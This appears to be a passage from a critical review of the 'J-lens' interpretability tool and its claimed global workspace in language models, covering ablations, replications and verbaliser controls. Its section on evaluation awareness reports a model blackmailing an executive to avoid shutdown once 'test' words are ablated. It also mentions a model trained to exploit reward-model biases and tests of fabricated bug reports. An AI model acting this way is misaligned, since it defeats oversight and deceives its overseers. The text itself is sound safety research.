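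The probe is built from real examples, in which Python has "def" and indented blocks where JavaScript has "function" and braces. Telling the model to imagine Python can't change the characters in the text it is given, so a probe that relies on these differences will not detect imagined Python, however the model represents it.

Suppose that, outside the J-space, one direction encodes "this text has Python syntax" and another, at right angles to it, encodes "treat this text as Python". Real Python moves the activation by 5 along the first direction, and the instruction moves it by 4 along the second. A probe built from real examples points along the first direction, so it reads 5 for real Python and 0 for the instruction. It therefore fails to detect a change almost as large as the one real Python causes.

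Removing the J-space component, which the team had to do to test the rest of the activation, adds to this. If an imagined property and a real one share mainly their name, the probe can no longer use what they have in common.

The lens score has a different problem because the instruction contains the word "Python", and the first set of experiments showed that merely mentioning a word can put it in the readout. The team doesn't report a version that mentions Python without asking the model to imagine anything. The units also make the two columns hard to compare. If the score for "python" hardly varies when nobody has mentioned Python, even a modest rise will amount to several standard deviations.

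A probe trained on imagined properties would test the claim more directly. One prompt could ask the model to imagine that the code is Python and not JavaScript, and the other could ask the reverse, so that both prompts mention both languages. Researchers would take the difference between the activations on the two prompts, remove its J-space component, and test the resulting probe on new code and new wordings. If the probe could tell the two instructions apart, then instructions can also change the part of the activation outside the J-space.

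### When a word is missing from the reading

The same experiment also produced the opposite result. A real past-tense sentence raised the tense probe's output by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the lens ranking, so anyone relying on the lens would have missed that the model had encoded the tense.

A concept can be missing from the readouts for several ordinary reasons. The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so "blackmail" appears at best as "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words that the reader has to combine. More abstract concepts may be spread over many tokens. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Even in the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found top tokens that they couldn't interpret, and they don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-token name, or content they failed to recognise.

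The lens's results also depend on its formula. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding et al., 2026) analyses the lens mathematically and proposes a modified version that is significantly better at reading out the correct intermediate concepts. A concept that the original lens misses may therefore still be in the activation.

One of the team's own tests shows how this can mislead an auditor. A user wrote to Opus 4.6 in English about drinking vodka late at night, and the model answered in Russian. An AI agent then had to judge whether the model had represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka". An earlier study had used a natural-language autoencoder, a trained tool that describes activations in free text, and concluded that the model had. The agent with the J-lens found no Russian-related words at those positions and answered that the model had no such representation.

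The autoencoder may be the tool that was wrong, since it can produce false output. The agent also saw only the top 25 tokens from a single layer. Either way, the empty readout didn't justify the agent's answer, only the conclusion that no Russian-related word ranked in the top 25 at that layer.

### Where the workspace begins and ends

The same caution applies to the claim that the workspace occupies a particular band of layers. The team numbers the layers from 0 to 100 by depth and places the workspace between about 38 and 92. It bases these limits on five statistics, all computed from the J-lens.

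| Statistic | Before about 38 | From about 38 to 92 | After about 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the J-lens vectors are arranged relative to one another | One pattern | A second pattern | A third pattern |
| How often a top lens token is the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly more often | Much more often |
| How sharply the readout favours a few tokens (kurtosis) | Hardly at all | Strongly | Less |
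| How long the top token persists across positions | No longer than chance | Longest | Falls back towards chance |
| Share of the residual stream's dimensions that the vectors fill | Small | Large | Larger still |

The five measures agree, but a single fault in the lens could affect all of them. Averaging may cancel all but a few directions between an early layer and the output, which would crowd the J-lens vectors into a small part of the residual stream, as in the last row of the table. The scores of different words would then tend to rise and fall together, so few words would stand out and the top one would carry little information. The results in the first four rows could therefore follow from the result in the fifth, even if the early layers were full of content that the model could put into words.

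In the last layers, changes in the lens's top token partly result from the lens's design, because the lens is nearly the same as the model's own output step there. Its top token should therefore match the model's next token and change as often as the text does.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They write that the layer effects could be artefacts of the method, and that the early layers may hold content in a form the lens cannot detect. They call their choice of the late boundary "somewhat post-hoc" and offer no principled definition of what separates a workspace representation from one about to become output. They also note that the transition is more gradual in some models and that sampling only 25 layers makes it look sharper than it is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists the restricted range of layers as a limitation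 of the lens.

An experiment with ambiguous inputs, whose main measurement doesn't use the lens, also found a change near layer 38, so the early boundary has some independent support, more than the late one has. Another check on the early layers would be to build the lens in two stages, with one averaged Jacobian from layer 10 to layer 40 and a second from layer 40 to the output. Each stage covers a shorter distance, so less should cancel out in the averaging. If the two-stage lens produced meaningful words at layer 10, their absence from the original lens's early-layer results would be a fault of that lens.

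Other results depend on the band's boundaries. The team often counts a word as present if it ranks high at any layer in the band, so a wider band gives each word more chances to be counted.

### How much the J-space holds

Global workspace theory describes a store with limited capacity. The team estimated the J-space's capacity by adding J-lens vectors one at a time to a reconstruction of an activation, stopping when the next vector improved the fit by less than a random direction would. The resulting count, which the team calls occupancy, had a median of about 25 vectors in the middle layers and close to zero in the early ones.

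Twenty-five vectors don't necessarily represent 25 separate thoughts. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that the method inflates the number, because several tokens can describe facets of one object or scene. Human working memory, by most estimates, holds only three or four items. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long point to an error in the opposite direction, since the model's workspace may contain concepts that have no J-lens vector and so aren't counted. Nobody knows which error is larger. The random directions could also inflate the estimate. If they are spread evenly over the residual stream while activations favour certain parts of it, almost any direction the model uses will fit better than a random one.

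The team tried to count ideas instead of vectors. It gave the model lists of 80 words and, at each comma, checked which list words ranked in the top 25 at any layer in the band. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read ranked that high at a time, and the number didn't grow as the list went on. At a single layer, it was one or two. When the words all came from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list ranked in the top 25 within the first few items, including animals that came later in the list. The team takes this to mean that the model was representing the category, not 80 individual animals. When the list changed from animals to colours, colour words quickly replaced the animals.

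Some of this limit comes from the ranking itself. When one word enters the top 25, another has to leave. Related words also take up places. After "shark" alone, the readout contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". If every list word brought in five related words, the top 25 would have room for only four list words, however many the model was representing.

The team found the same overall pattern when they varied the cutoff, so the limit of 25 places is unlikely to explain everything. But a ranking is relative at any cutoff, so it would be better to track the coordinate of "shark" itself. If that coordinate shrinks as new words arrive, the concept is fading, but if it stays the same while others overtake it, the concept is still there and only its rank has changed.

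An experiment with two simultaneous tasks gives better evidence of competition. While copying a sentence, the model had to concentrate on two concepts, or on one concept and a sum. When one of two concepts was in the top 10, the other was there too 46 per cent of the time, close to the 53 per cent expected if they appeared independently. A concept and the answer to a sum appeared together only 9 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 29 per cent. The ranking alone doesn't explain this lower rate, because a top-10 list has room for both and two concepts appeared in it together almost as often as expected.

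The same experiment shows how easily a lens reading can be mistaken for a measure of performance. The answer to the sum reached the lens's top five on 95 per cent of trials when the model had only the sum to work on, and on 72 per cent when it also had to hold a concept. Dehaene and Naccache describe this as a moderate decline in the model's performance. But the team measured how often the answer appeared in the lens, not how often the model got the sum right. The model might have computed the answer just as reliably in a form the lens doesn't read. Asking it for the answer afterwards would show whether holding the concept made the model less accurate.

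The other figure for capacity is the J-space's share of the variance. With the number of vectors set to the median occupancy, the J-lens vectors explained at most 10 per cent more of the activation than random directions did. Gurnee and colleagues cite this as evidence that the J-space has limited capacity, but variance measures the size of a signal, not how much content it carries.

Suppose an activation has a "spider" coordinate with variance 1, and its other coordinates have a total variance of 19. The "spider" coordinate then accounts for 1/20 of the variance, or 5 per cent. If we ignore the model's rescaling steps, multiplying that coordinate by four and dividing every later weight applied to it by four leaves all later computations unchanged. But the coordinate's variance rises to 16 and its share to 16/35, or 46 per cent, although the model still represents the same thing and uses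 it in the same way.

The share also depends on the vocabulary. For Haiku 4.5, the team built an "oracle lens", which describes an activation with short phrases instead of single tokens. It explained 31 per cent of the variance on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 10 per cent, because the team first rescaled the activations so that all directions varied equally. A better set of words or phrases could raise either figure.

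### Choosing which words to ablate

Even when the outcome is the model's behaviour, the lens can influence a result through the choice of words to test. The clearest case is an experiment on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In the scenario, an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Some models respond with blackmail. Sonnet 4.5 usually declined and remarked that the situation looked like a test.

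The team collected tokens that ranked in the lens's top 20 somewhere in six versions of this prompt, and kept the 28 that clearly referred to artificiality, such as "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation". It then ablated the vectors for these tokens throughout the middle layers on the same six prompts and sampled 30 responses to each prompt.

| Outcome | No ablation | 28 words ablated |
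|---|---|---|
| The model states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| The model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The fall from 71 to 3 per cent is the less informative result. Ablating a word's vector makes that word less likely on average, and the list contains many of the words a model would generate to indicate that it is being tested. The ablation could therefore have made the model less able to produce those words without making it less likely to detect a test.

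The increase in blackmail doesn't have this problem, because the list contains no words for blackmail. It is also unlikely to be luck. If the ablation made no difference and the responses were independent, all 13 attempts would fall in the ablated half about 1 time in 10,000. Something about the ablation made blackmail more likely. The team attributes the change to the loss of evaluation awareness, but removing 28 active directions at every position could also have made the model less careful in general. Words such as "fake", "sham" and "fals" may also matter to how the model represents dishonesty.

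To find out, one would ablate a different set of 28 words. Words chosen at random from the whole vocabulary would be a weak control, since most of them would be inactive. The control words should also come from the top 20 on these prompts, be unrelated to testing or blackmail, and change the activation by the same amount when removed. Gurnee and colleagues report no such control for this experiment. In their appendix, they use 100 unrelated words, including "recipe" and "guitar", but only as a baseline for a score that measures evaluation awareness, and they don't ablate them.

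Another of their experiments suggests that the control could matter. The team trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted, which also made it more honest when it wasn't interrupted. In both the trained model and the original, the team then ablated ethics-related words whose lens readings had risen after the training. On a test about admitting to a fabricated software bug, ablation raised the trained model's dishonesty score from 0.07 to 0.22, while the original's stayed at 0.25. On a second test, about deceptive instructions, ablation raised both scores, the trained model's from 0.05 to 0.23 and the original's from 0.38 to 0.48. Ablating ethical words can therefore make a model behave worse even if it never had the training whose effect the ablation was meant to undo.

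An SAE feature that responds to suspicious or fabricated content provides some support for the team's reading of the blackmail experiment. Suppressing the feature reduced the number of responses that called the scenario a test from 28 of 50 to 10 of 50. The feature comes from a separately trained tool, but the team used the J-lens to interpret it. The result also concerns what the model said, not whether it attempted blackmail.

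Using the same six prompts to choose the words and to test them is also a problem, because the team chose words that were active on these prompts, where ablating them was most likely to have an effect. This isn't the plainest form of double dipping, since the team didn't choose words by their effect on blackmail. Sampling 30 responses per prompt makes the estimate for those six prompts more precise but reveals little about other prompts. In another scenario, the model might represent the same suspicion with words that aren't on the list, such as "staged" or "drill".

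The team has done a test of this kind for readings. It fixed a score based on two words, "fictional" and "simulation", and applied it to other transcripts from Opus 4.6. Rewriting test prompts to look more like real use lowered the average score in all eleven sets of evaluations, and the drop was significant in eight. The two words therefore track something about artificial prompts well beyond the blackmail scenario.

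The ablation has had no comparable test. Researchers could fix the list of 28 evaluation words and a matched control list, then ablate each in new scenarios that tempt the model into misconduct other than blackmail. If misconduct rose only when they ablated the evaluation words, this would be good evidence that awareness of being tested restrains the model. If it rose equally with both lists, the 13 blackmail attempts would probably reflect the disturbance caused by ablation itself. If neither list had an effect, the original result might hold only for the prompts that supplied the words.

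## Do the findings hold without the tool, and in other models?

Nearly all the evidence so far uses the J-lens at some step, to supply a direction, sort features or measure an outcome. The lens's construction can't explain a result that doesn't depend on the lens. Gurnee and colleagues report a few such results, and older methods have produced others. Experiments with related lenses, or with the same lens on other models, remove less of the overlap.

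### Half one country, half another

Before the first layer, a language model converts each token into a fixed vector called its embedding. Gurnee and colleagues took ordinary sentences, such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, and replaced the country's embedding with a blend of two:

(1 − α)·e_B + α·e_A

Here e_A and e_B are the embeddings of the two countries, and α runs from 0 (only B) to 1 (only A). The team used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences and recorded the activation at the blended token in every layer they sampled.

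They then drew a line from the activation that pure B produces to the one that pure A produces, in the same sentence and layer, and measured how far along it the blend's activation lay. This projection share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A by definition, but the method doesn't fix its value for blends. In the early layers, the share rose smoothly with α. From around layer 38, where the team places the start of the workspace, it stayed near 0 or near 1 and jumped from one to the other at some threshold. For the most ambiguous blend, the middle-layer activations usually lay near one country's activation in some sentences and near the other's in the rest.

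The team ran this test because the brain version of global workspace theory predicts that content enters the workspace through "ignition", a sudden, all-or-none amplification of one interpretation. In the first draft of their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache said the team had yet to demonstrate ignition. They later added that the new analysis shows the J-space moving quickly to an all-or-none representation of one possibility.

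The main measurement doesn't use the lens, so it is good evidence that something changes in the first half of the network. It is weaker evidence for a boundary at layer 38. An appendix reports the range of α over which the share goes from 10 to 90 per cent. This range narrows steeply between about layers 21 and 42, so the sharpening is well under way before the workspace is supposed to begin.

Sharpening doesn't require a workspace either. If each layer slightly exaggerates the lean it receives, the effect compounds. A small lean multiplied by 1.3 at each of ten layers becomes about 14 times as large, then levels off near one of the two countries. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist who studies theories of consciousness, likewise describes "ignition" here as just the model committing to an interpretation,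 which one would expect after giving it an ambiguous input.

The team does find that the J-space sharpens earlier and more completely than the rest of the activation. They compare the component along the two countries' J-lens vectors with what remains after removing the 16 most active J-lens vectors. But the remainder also settles on one country by the middle of the workspace layers. Its slower change could come from the input, because the residual stream may still carry part of the blended embedding. If that part accounts for 40 per cent of the squared distance between the two pure activations, it alone would keep an even blend's score at 0.2 or 0.8, instead of 0 or 1, after everything else had fully settled on one country.

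This test also differs from neuroscientists' experiments on ignition, which use stimuli so weak that people only sometimes see them. The blended token always names some country at full strength, so the experiment shows how the model selects between two countries but not whether a faint stimulus enters the J-space at all. Dehaene and Naccache suggest showing a multimodal model an image at different contrasts and checking whether the J-space switches on at a threshold while earlier layers respond gradually. With text, one could blend a country's embedding with a neutral one.

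### Arithmetic and the model's weights

A second result without the lens concerns steps the model doesn't write out. To work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 has to get from 21 to 42 to 49. The team averaged its activations over many prompts in which the first step gave some other number, then subtracted the average over prompts in which that step gave 21. Adding the difference to the residual stream at a single layer changed the final answer accordingly around layer 71, but not at earlier or later layers. The same procedure worked for 42 around layer 79, and for 49 only in the last few layers.

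The J-lens first shows each number at about the layer where changing it affects the outcome. Neither the vectors nor the outcome in this experiment came from the lens, so the agreement is strong evidence that its readings can track real steps in a calculation. If the numbers in the readout had been by-products, there would be no reason for the two methods to pick out the same layers in the same order. Nanda thinks the agreement rules out many ways the lens results could have been spurious.

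But any system that calculates in stages has to store its intermediate results. A circuit that handled only arithmetic could hold 21 and pass it to the next step without making it available to anything else. The result is therefore evidence for internal reasoning, one of the five workspace properties, but little evidence for the others.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the weights alone to measure how unevenly attention heads respond to the directions that MLP neurons write to. A high score means that some heads are oriented towards these directions. Near the start of the workspace, the score is moderately higher than for random directions, but it returns to normal soon afterwards. This is some evidence of a change at that depth, but it doesn't show whether a band continues to layer 92.

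### Teaching a model what it would say

The workspace account also led the team to try an unusual method they call counterfactual reflection training. If a model reasons silently with the representations it uses to speak, changing what it *would* say about a situation should change how it acts in that situation, even when nobody asks it to say anything.

They took ten thousand tasks from Haiku 4.5's training environments, had the model start each one, and interrupted it partway through with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce a good answer, they gave the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and asked it to reflect on its situation in its own words. They then trained the model to write the reflection without the principles. The training targeted only these reflections, not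 the model's ordinary work.

In the tests, nobody interrupted the model or asked it to reflect. In one test, the model was given 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one, and was asked for a brief progress summary. The model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 0 means openly admitting the fabrication and 1 means presenting it as real. The other test used 100 role-plays with a hidden deceptive instruction, such as to exaggerate a client's legal risk to charge more. The deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, mostly because the model more often refused the instruction and told the user about it.

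These scores come from what the model wrote, so the lens played no part in the improvement. But the improvement may have nothing to do with a workspace. The model had practised candidly assessing its own work on thousands of transcripts, and honesty training may generalise. The fabrication test is particularly close to the training, since a request for a progress summary is also a user's question about work in progress. The role-plays are less similar to the training, but a model that has written ten thousand reflections on ethical principles may become more honest in general.

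Nanda likes the method but thinks it is weak evidence for the paper's main claims, because several theories of how language models work could have suggested it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* itself cites earlier work in which training on written reasoning changed a model's behaviour even after the researchers stopped asking for the reasoning.

Training a second model on the same reflections, shuffled so that each follows the wrong transcript, would test the rival explanation. According to the workspace account, a reflection matters because it is what the model would say in that particular situation. If the shuffled reflections improved honesty just as much, the effect would more likely come from general practice at writing about ethics.

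The team's own argument against a general effect depends on the lens, because it relies on the ablation of ethics-related words described above. The ablation covered 176 words for the fabrication test and 63 for the role-plays. On the fabrication test, it reduced the gap between the two models from 0.18 to 0.03, removing most of the benefit of training. On the role-plays, it reduced the gap only from 0.33 to 0.25, since the original model also got worse. About three quarters of the role-play gap therefore remained after the removal of the words that were supposed to explain it.

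The original model's score on the fabrication test stayed at 0.25 under the same ablation, but this is a weak control. The team picked words that had become more active in the trained model, so ablating them probably removes less from the original. The team started from the words whose readings had risen most, then kept those on a curated list of ethical and reflective terms. Ablating a similar amount of the discarded words in the trained model would be a better control, because it would show whether the ethical content matters or whether any disturbance of the newly trained activity would undo the improvement.

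Even a clear result would not rule out the rival explanation, because general honesty training could also make words such as "honest" and "truth" more active. Removing their vectors would then weaken the honesty regardless of how the model acquired it.

### Three other ways of reading words

The logit lens and the tuned lens also turn activations into lists of words. The team compared them with the J-lens on six sets of prompts about facts that take two steps, associations, translation, order of operations, rhymes and misspelled words. For each prompt, they knew which unspoken word the model should need along the way, and checked how high each lens ranked it.

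| Lens | How it gets from a middle layer to words | Finding the unspoken word | Predicting the model's next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens | Average effect of the activation on later outputs | Best on all six sets | Worst through most of the network |
| Logit lens | Output step, applied without correction | Second overall | Between the other two |
| Tuned lens | A map trained to match the model's output | Worst overall | Best at every layer |

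On one prompt, the model has to go from "color" to "Mars" to "red". The J-lens shows all three in that order. The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it produces fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens goes straight to "red" at layer 38 and stays there.

The logit lens uses no Jacobian, so it lacks the J-lens's built-in preference for directions that later layers amplify. Its vector for a word is simply the word's output direction w. Adding a little of this to an activation changes the word's average score in proportion to

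w · J_l w

This quantity can be negative, unlike the corresponding one for the J-lens, which was a squared length. Part of the push passes along the residual stream unchanged, which favours a positive effect, but the formula no longer guarantees one. Logit-lens swaps can still redirect answers, although less often than J-lens swaps, and this is therefore useful evidence that averaging Jacobians didn't create the whole phenomenon.

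The logit lens also misses things that the J-lens finds. The team examined a model that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit the biases of the systems that score its answers. The J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's replies to ordinary questions, and the logit lens showed neither. The model's objective was known because those researchers had trained it in. Nanda is impressed, but warns that this kind of training can keep its narrow subject active in a model all the time, so the same signal may be harder to find in ordinary models.

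Agreement between the three lenses is weak support for a *verbal* workspace, because all of them can describe an activation only in words. If a model also held spatial layouts or unnamed plans in a shared store, every lens would miss them and the store would look verbal. Agreement is also weak evidence about the first third of the network, where none of the lenses gives meaningful readings, because they could all be failing for the same reason.

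The template lens, described above, seems more independent because it doesn't calculate any gradients. It covers about 12,700 words, and for each one Claude wrote short passages that lead up to it. From the activations at the end of these passages, the team computed

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is the average activation before the word w, μ is the average over the other words, Σ describes how activations vary across the passages, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. The result is the direction that best separates moments when the model is about to say w from moments when it isn't.

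However, a theorem called Stein's lemma connects the two lenses. If activations x follow a normal distribution and g is a smooth function of them, then

average gradient of g = Σ⁻¹ · average of g(x)(x − μ)

If g is the probability that the next word is w, the left side is close to what the J-lens computes, and the right side is close to the template. The match is only approximate, because real activations aren't normally distributed and the next word depends on more than one activation. To the extent that it holds, the two lenses estimate the same thing in different ways. Their agreement is a good check on the estimate, but it does little to test whether the thing estimated is a workspace.

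The template lens handles longer names better than the J-lens in readings as well as in swaps. On 126 two-step prompts, the J-lens found the unspoken concept much less often as the concept's name grew longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length.

The tuned lens predicts the model's output best but is worst at finding the unspoken steps, while the J-lens does the reverse. This counts against the objection that any tool fitted to a model's output would find "Mars" because the output depends on it. A tool can evidently predict well what a model will say without revealing how the model gets there.

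Some of this contrast may arise because the tuned lens is trained to predict only the next token, while the J-lens includes effects on all later ones. On associations and rhymes, where the tuned lens found almost nothing, the team took readings at points where the next token was a full stop or a line break. A lens trained to predict the next token is unlikely to show anything else there. Training a tuned lens to predict later tokens would show how much of its failure comes from predicting only the next one and how much from learning correlations instead of measuring effects.

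### What replication on another model can test

Repeating J-lens experiments on a different model can show that a result isn't peculiar to Claude, but it cannot remove circularity, because an effect of the lens's construction will appear wherever the lens is used. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) make this concern more precise in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, showing that the lens is biased toward "coherent" features, which are roughly directions where a small disturbance grows strongly and consistently. When they altered a task to make features more or less coherent, the lens's response changed as predicted. They take no position on whether such features form a global workspace, but find that the bias explains earlier results with the lens.

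The most important replications are therefore of results that the formula does not determine. Nanda's contribution to the external commentary includes several, done with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B. They built the lens from 25 prompts of 128 tokens and wrote new test questions suited to a weaker model. For comparison, they also swapped the answer itself, used the Chinese word for the unspoken concept, and read the concept with the logit lens.

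| Test on Qwen | Result |
|---|---|
| Swapping an item the model is about to name | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Unspoken concepts in multilingual prompts | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Misspelled words | Replicated |
| Associations | Poor scores, but Nanda counts it as a success |
| Facts that take two steps | Some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better |
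| Rhymes and arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda concludes that the core claims replicate. This is fair for the claim that Qwen has readable intermediate concepts, but the evidence for unspoken reasoning is much weaker than in Claude. Two-step facts, rhymes and arithmetic provide some of the best evidence in Claude, but none provides clear evidence in Qwen. The two-step result is the most problematic. In Claude, the earlier effect of swapping the unspoken concept is the main reason to think that the model computes the answer from it. In Qwen, the "France" vector could have changed the answer merely because it resembles the "Paris" vector.

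Nanda suggests that the replication may have failed on the two-step questions because they were easy enough for Qwen to answer without a separate step. For the rhymes and arithmetic, he suspects experimenter error or Qwen's limited ability. He accepts the poor scores on associations because the test allowed only one correct word and related words ranked well above unrelated ones. Each judgement is reasonable, but together they make it hard to say what a failed replication would have looked like. Checking beforehand that the model can do the task, and deciding how large an effect would count as a replication, would settle this.

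Qwen's vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens, which let the group find something the Claude experiments could not have shown. Phrases meaning "what does it mean" ranked highly when the input was a pun, a crossword clue or a line of verse without context. Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to identify, for example, "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a pun. The finding is preliminary, since ablating the same tokens did very little and strong steering can simply disrupt a model.

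If this finding holds up, it shows how much the contents of the J-space depend on the vocabulary. Claude might represent the same puzzlement about a sentence but have no single token for it, and then its J-lens would show nothing. Two models' readouts may therefore differ because their vocabularies differ.

Other people have built the lens for more models. *JLence* reimplements it from scratch for small Qwen and Gemma models and checks its derivatives against directly measured changes. *jspace lenses* provides ready-made versions for five open models. Nanda's group made a rough version for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four prompts. So the method is easy to reproduce, which makes the larger claims easier to test but doesn't confirm them.

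### Do other models have the same three blocks?

The three patterns mentioned above in how Sonnet 4.5's J-lens vectors are arranged come from centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures whether vectors that are close together in one layer are also close together in another. A plot comparing every pair of layers shows three blocks, and the large middle one is the proposed workspace.

Hoel discusses similar plots for a range of open models, which show no such clear division because some have no sharp blocks and others have too many. He regards this as a serious problem because many of these models can also reason in several steps. He credits the analysis only to "someone at Prime Intellect", an AI company, and warns that it isn't his own work or an exact replication. Nanda's group provides firmer evidence for the same point. The blocks in their plot for Qwen are less clean, and the middle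 looks like two or three overlapping bands.

Using too few prompts probably doesn't explain such differences. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* compares two lenses for one model, each built from a separate set of 125 prompts. Their vectors were arranged almost identically, with a median CKA of 0.997 between matching layers. The number of layers in the plot matters more, and the Claude team sampled only 25. If the arrangement changes gradually over eight layers and the plot includes every fourth layer, the whole change takes up only two cells.

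Hoel treats the blocks as one of the few findings that aren't built into the lens, because the lens calculates a new Jacobian for each layer. But these calculations overlap heavily. The Jacobian at layer 40 includes the effects of every layer from 41 onwards, and the Jacobian at layer 39 includes those same effects plus layer 40's. Neighbouring layers will therefore tend to have similar J-lens vectors in any network. The lens doesn't determine whether the differences build up evenly or concentrate at a few borders.

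One can look for the same borders without the lens by comparing activations directly. *Similarity of neural networks representations* (2026) describes a central "reasoning plateau" in such a comparison, with separate regions for encoding the input and decoding the output. It also gives a formula suggesting a simple reason for the plateau. Each layer adds an update to the residual stream, so the activations at two layers differ only by the updates in between. If these updates are small compared with what the stream already contains, the two layers will look alike whatever the updates do.

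For example, suppose the updates between two layers are unrelated to the existing stream, lie in different dimensions and are spread out in a similar way. The CKA between the layers is then 0.71 if the updates are as long as the existing activation, and 0.99 if they are a third as long. A middle block could therefore appear simply because the stream has grown large by then and each layer changes it only slightly.

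The lack of blocks in open models is a problem for the claim that language models in general have a workspace with clear borders. It is less of a problem for the idea of a shared store, which could have gradual edges. The blocks in Sonnet 4.5 show where its representations change most, but that is not enough to identify the middle ones as a workspace.

### What earlier methods had found

Gurnee and colleagues cite several earlier findings that resemble parts of their account. These findings came from other methods, so they are some of the most independent support available, but each concerns only one or two of the workspace properties.

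Urbina-Rodríguez and colleagues found a "synergistic core" in the middle layers of language models and also connected it with global workspace theory. Information is synergistic when two sources provide it together but neither provides it alone. If two people each toss a coin, you need to see both coins to know whether they match. Information is redundant when either source provides it alone. The early and late layers were more redundant than the middle ones. This is relevant to the idea that a workspace integrates separate pieces of information, and to where in the network that happens. It doesn't show that the model can report the combined information. The location also isn't very surprising, since the first layers are still close to the individual input tokens and the last ones are preparing a single output.

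Janiak and colleagues gradually changed one input into another and found that activations in the middle layers stay nearly constant over a range of inputs, then change abruptly. Their experiment is similar to the one with blended countries and concerns the same property, ignition. Their finding makes the blended-country result more credible as a fact about language models, but also less distinctive, because the stable regions are a feature of the activations as a whole and not of a special set of verbal directions.

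Evidence of unspoken reasoning also predates the J-lens. Li and colleagues used the logit lens to find the intermediate answer to two-step questions and changed the final answer by intervening on it. Like the J-lens, their method relies on vocabulary, but it doesn't use an averaged Jacobian. As evidence for broadcast, Gurnee and colleagues cite work on function vectors, which represent a task such as giving a word's opposite. A few attention heads carry these vectors between positions, at about the same depth as the heads that carry J-lens vectors.

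Bogdan and Lindsey, who both later worked on the J-lens paper, studied how models store facts about the people or things in a text. They found that a model can store a fact in one form while the text is discussing its subject and in another form after the text moves on. The model can use only the first form to answer direct questions about the fact. This is relevant to both report and selectivity, because the information is present in both cases but the model can report it in only one.

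These studies support different properties with different measurements. The global workspace claim requires one set of representations to have all of these properties, but the earlier work does not establish that the synergistic information, the stable regions and the reportable facts involve the same directions. The only attempts to show this so far have used the J-lens.

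## How have controls exposed the same problem in other interpretability tools?

Nobody seems to have tried the J-lens on wordless output directions, but researchers have run comparable controls on several other interpretability tools. In some cases most of the evidence disappeared, and in others the control itself was flawed.

### Asking a second model about an activation

The J-lens produces lists of single words. Other tools use a second language model, the verbaliser, to describe activations in sentences. A researcher takes an activation from the target model, inserts it into the verbaliser and asks a question, such as which currency the country in the text uses. The answer is meant to reveal what information the target model contains or is computing, but the verbaliser also contains information of its own. If the activation shows that the text was about the United States, the verbaliser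 can answer "dollar" regardless of what information the target model contains about money.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two activation verbalisation methods. Patchscopes, which needs no training, inserts the activation from one token into each layer of the verbaliser in turn, and an answer counts as correct if it appears in any of the outputs. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations and gives it the activations from every token. Earlier studies had evaluated both methods on factual questions, such as which sport an athlete plays or which constellation a star belongs to. Li and colleagues added a baseline that received the original text and the question, but no activations.

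| Correct answers, averaged over six kinds of question | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The text alone matched or beat both methods, so the benchmark can't show whether a verbaliser adds anything to what the prompt already contains. The verbalisers may still have used the activations, since a tool that read them perfectly might also have only matched the text.

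The team next trained a model to reconstruct the input text from activations, and gave the reconstruction to a language model with no access to the activations. The language model named the right currency 82 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for LIT on the same layer. It did worse on athletes' sports, at 76 per cent against LIT's 83. A verbaliser could therefore have got most of its score by recovering the input text and then answering from facts learned in training.

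To separate the two models' knowledge, the team needed facts that only the target model had learned. They fine-tuned it on biographies of invented people, each with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes. In the first version, the attributes matched what each person's name suggested, and LIT gave the right country 72 per cent of the time. In the second, the team shuffled the attributes among the people, and that figure fell to 3 per cent. In the third, both the people and their attributes came from a fantasy world. Both methods scored zero on all six attributes, although the target model had learned them.

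The fall from 72 to 3 per cent suggests that the verbaliser had been guessing from the names. Its answers about the shuffled people also matched their original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned. The zero scores are harder to interpret, because the activations might not have contained the fantasy facts in a readable form. On a later version with at most ten values per attribute, even a linear probe trained on the activations was right only 18 to 38 per cent of the time.

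The reverse experiment avoids this difficulty. The team taught the fantasy facts to the verbaliser but not to the target model. LIT gave the "right" answer 12 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes 24 to 50 per cent. Lucky guesses could explain some of these answers, but probably not the higher figures. The target model had never learned the facts, so the verbaliser must have supplied them.

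### Secrets that are not in the text

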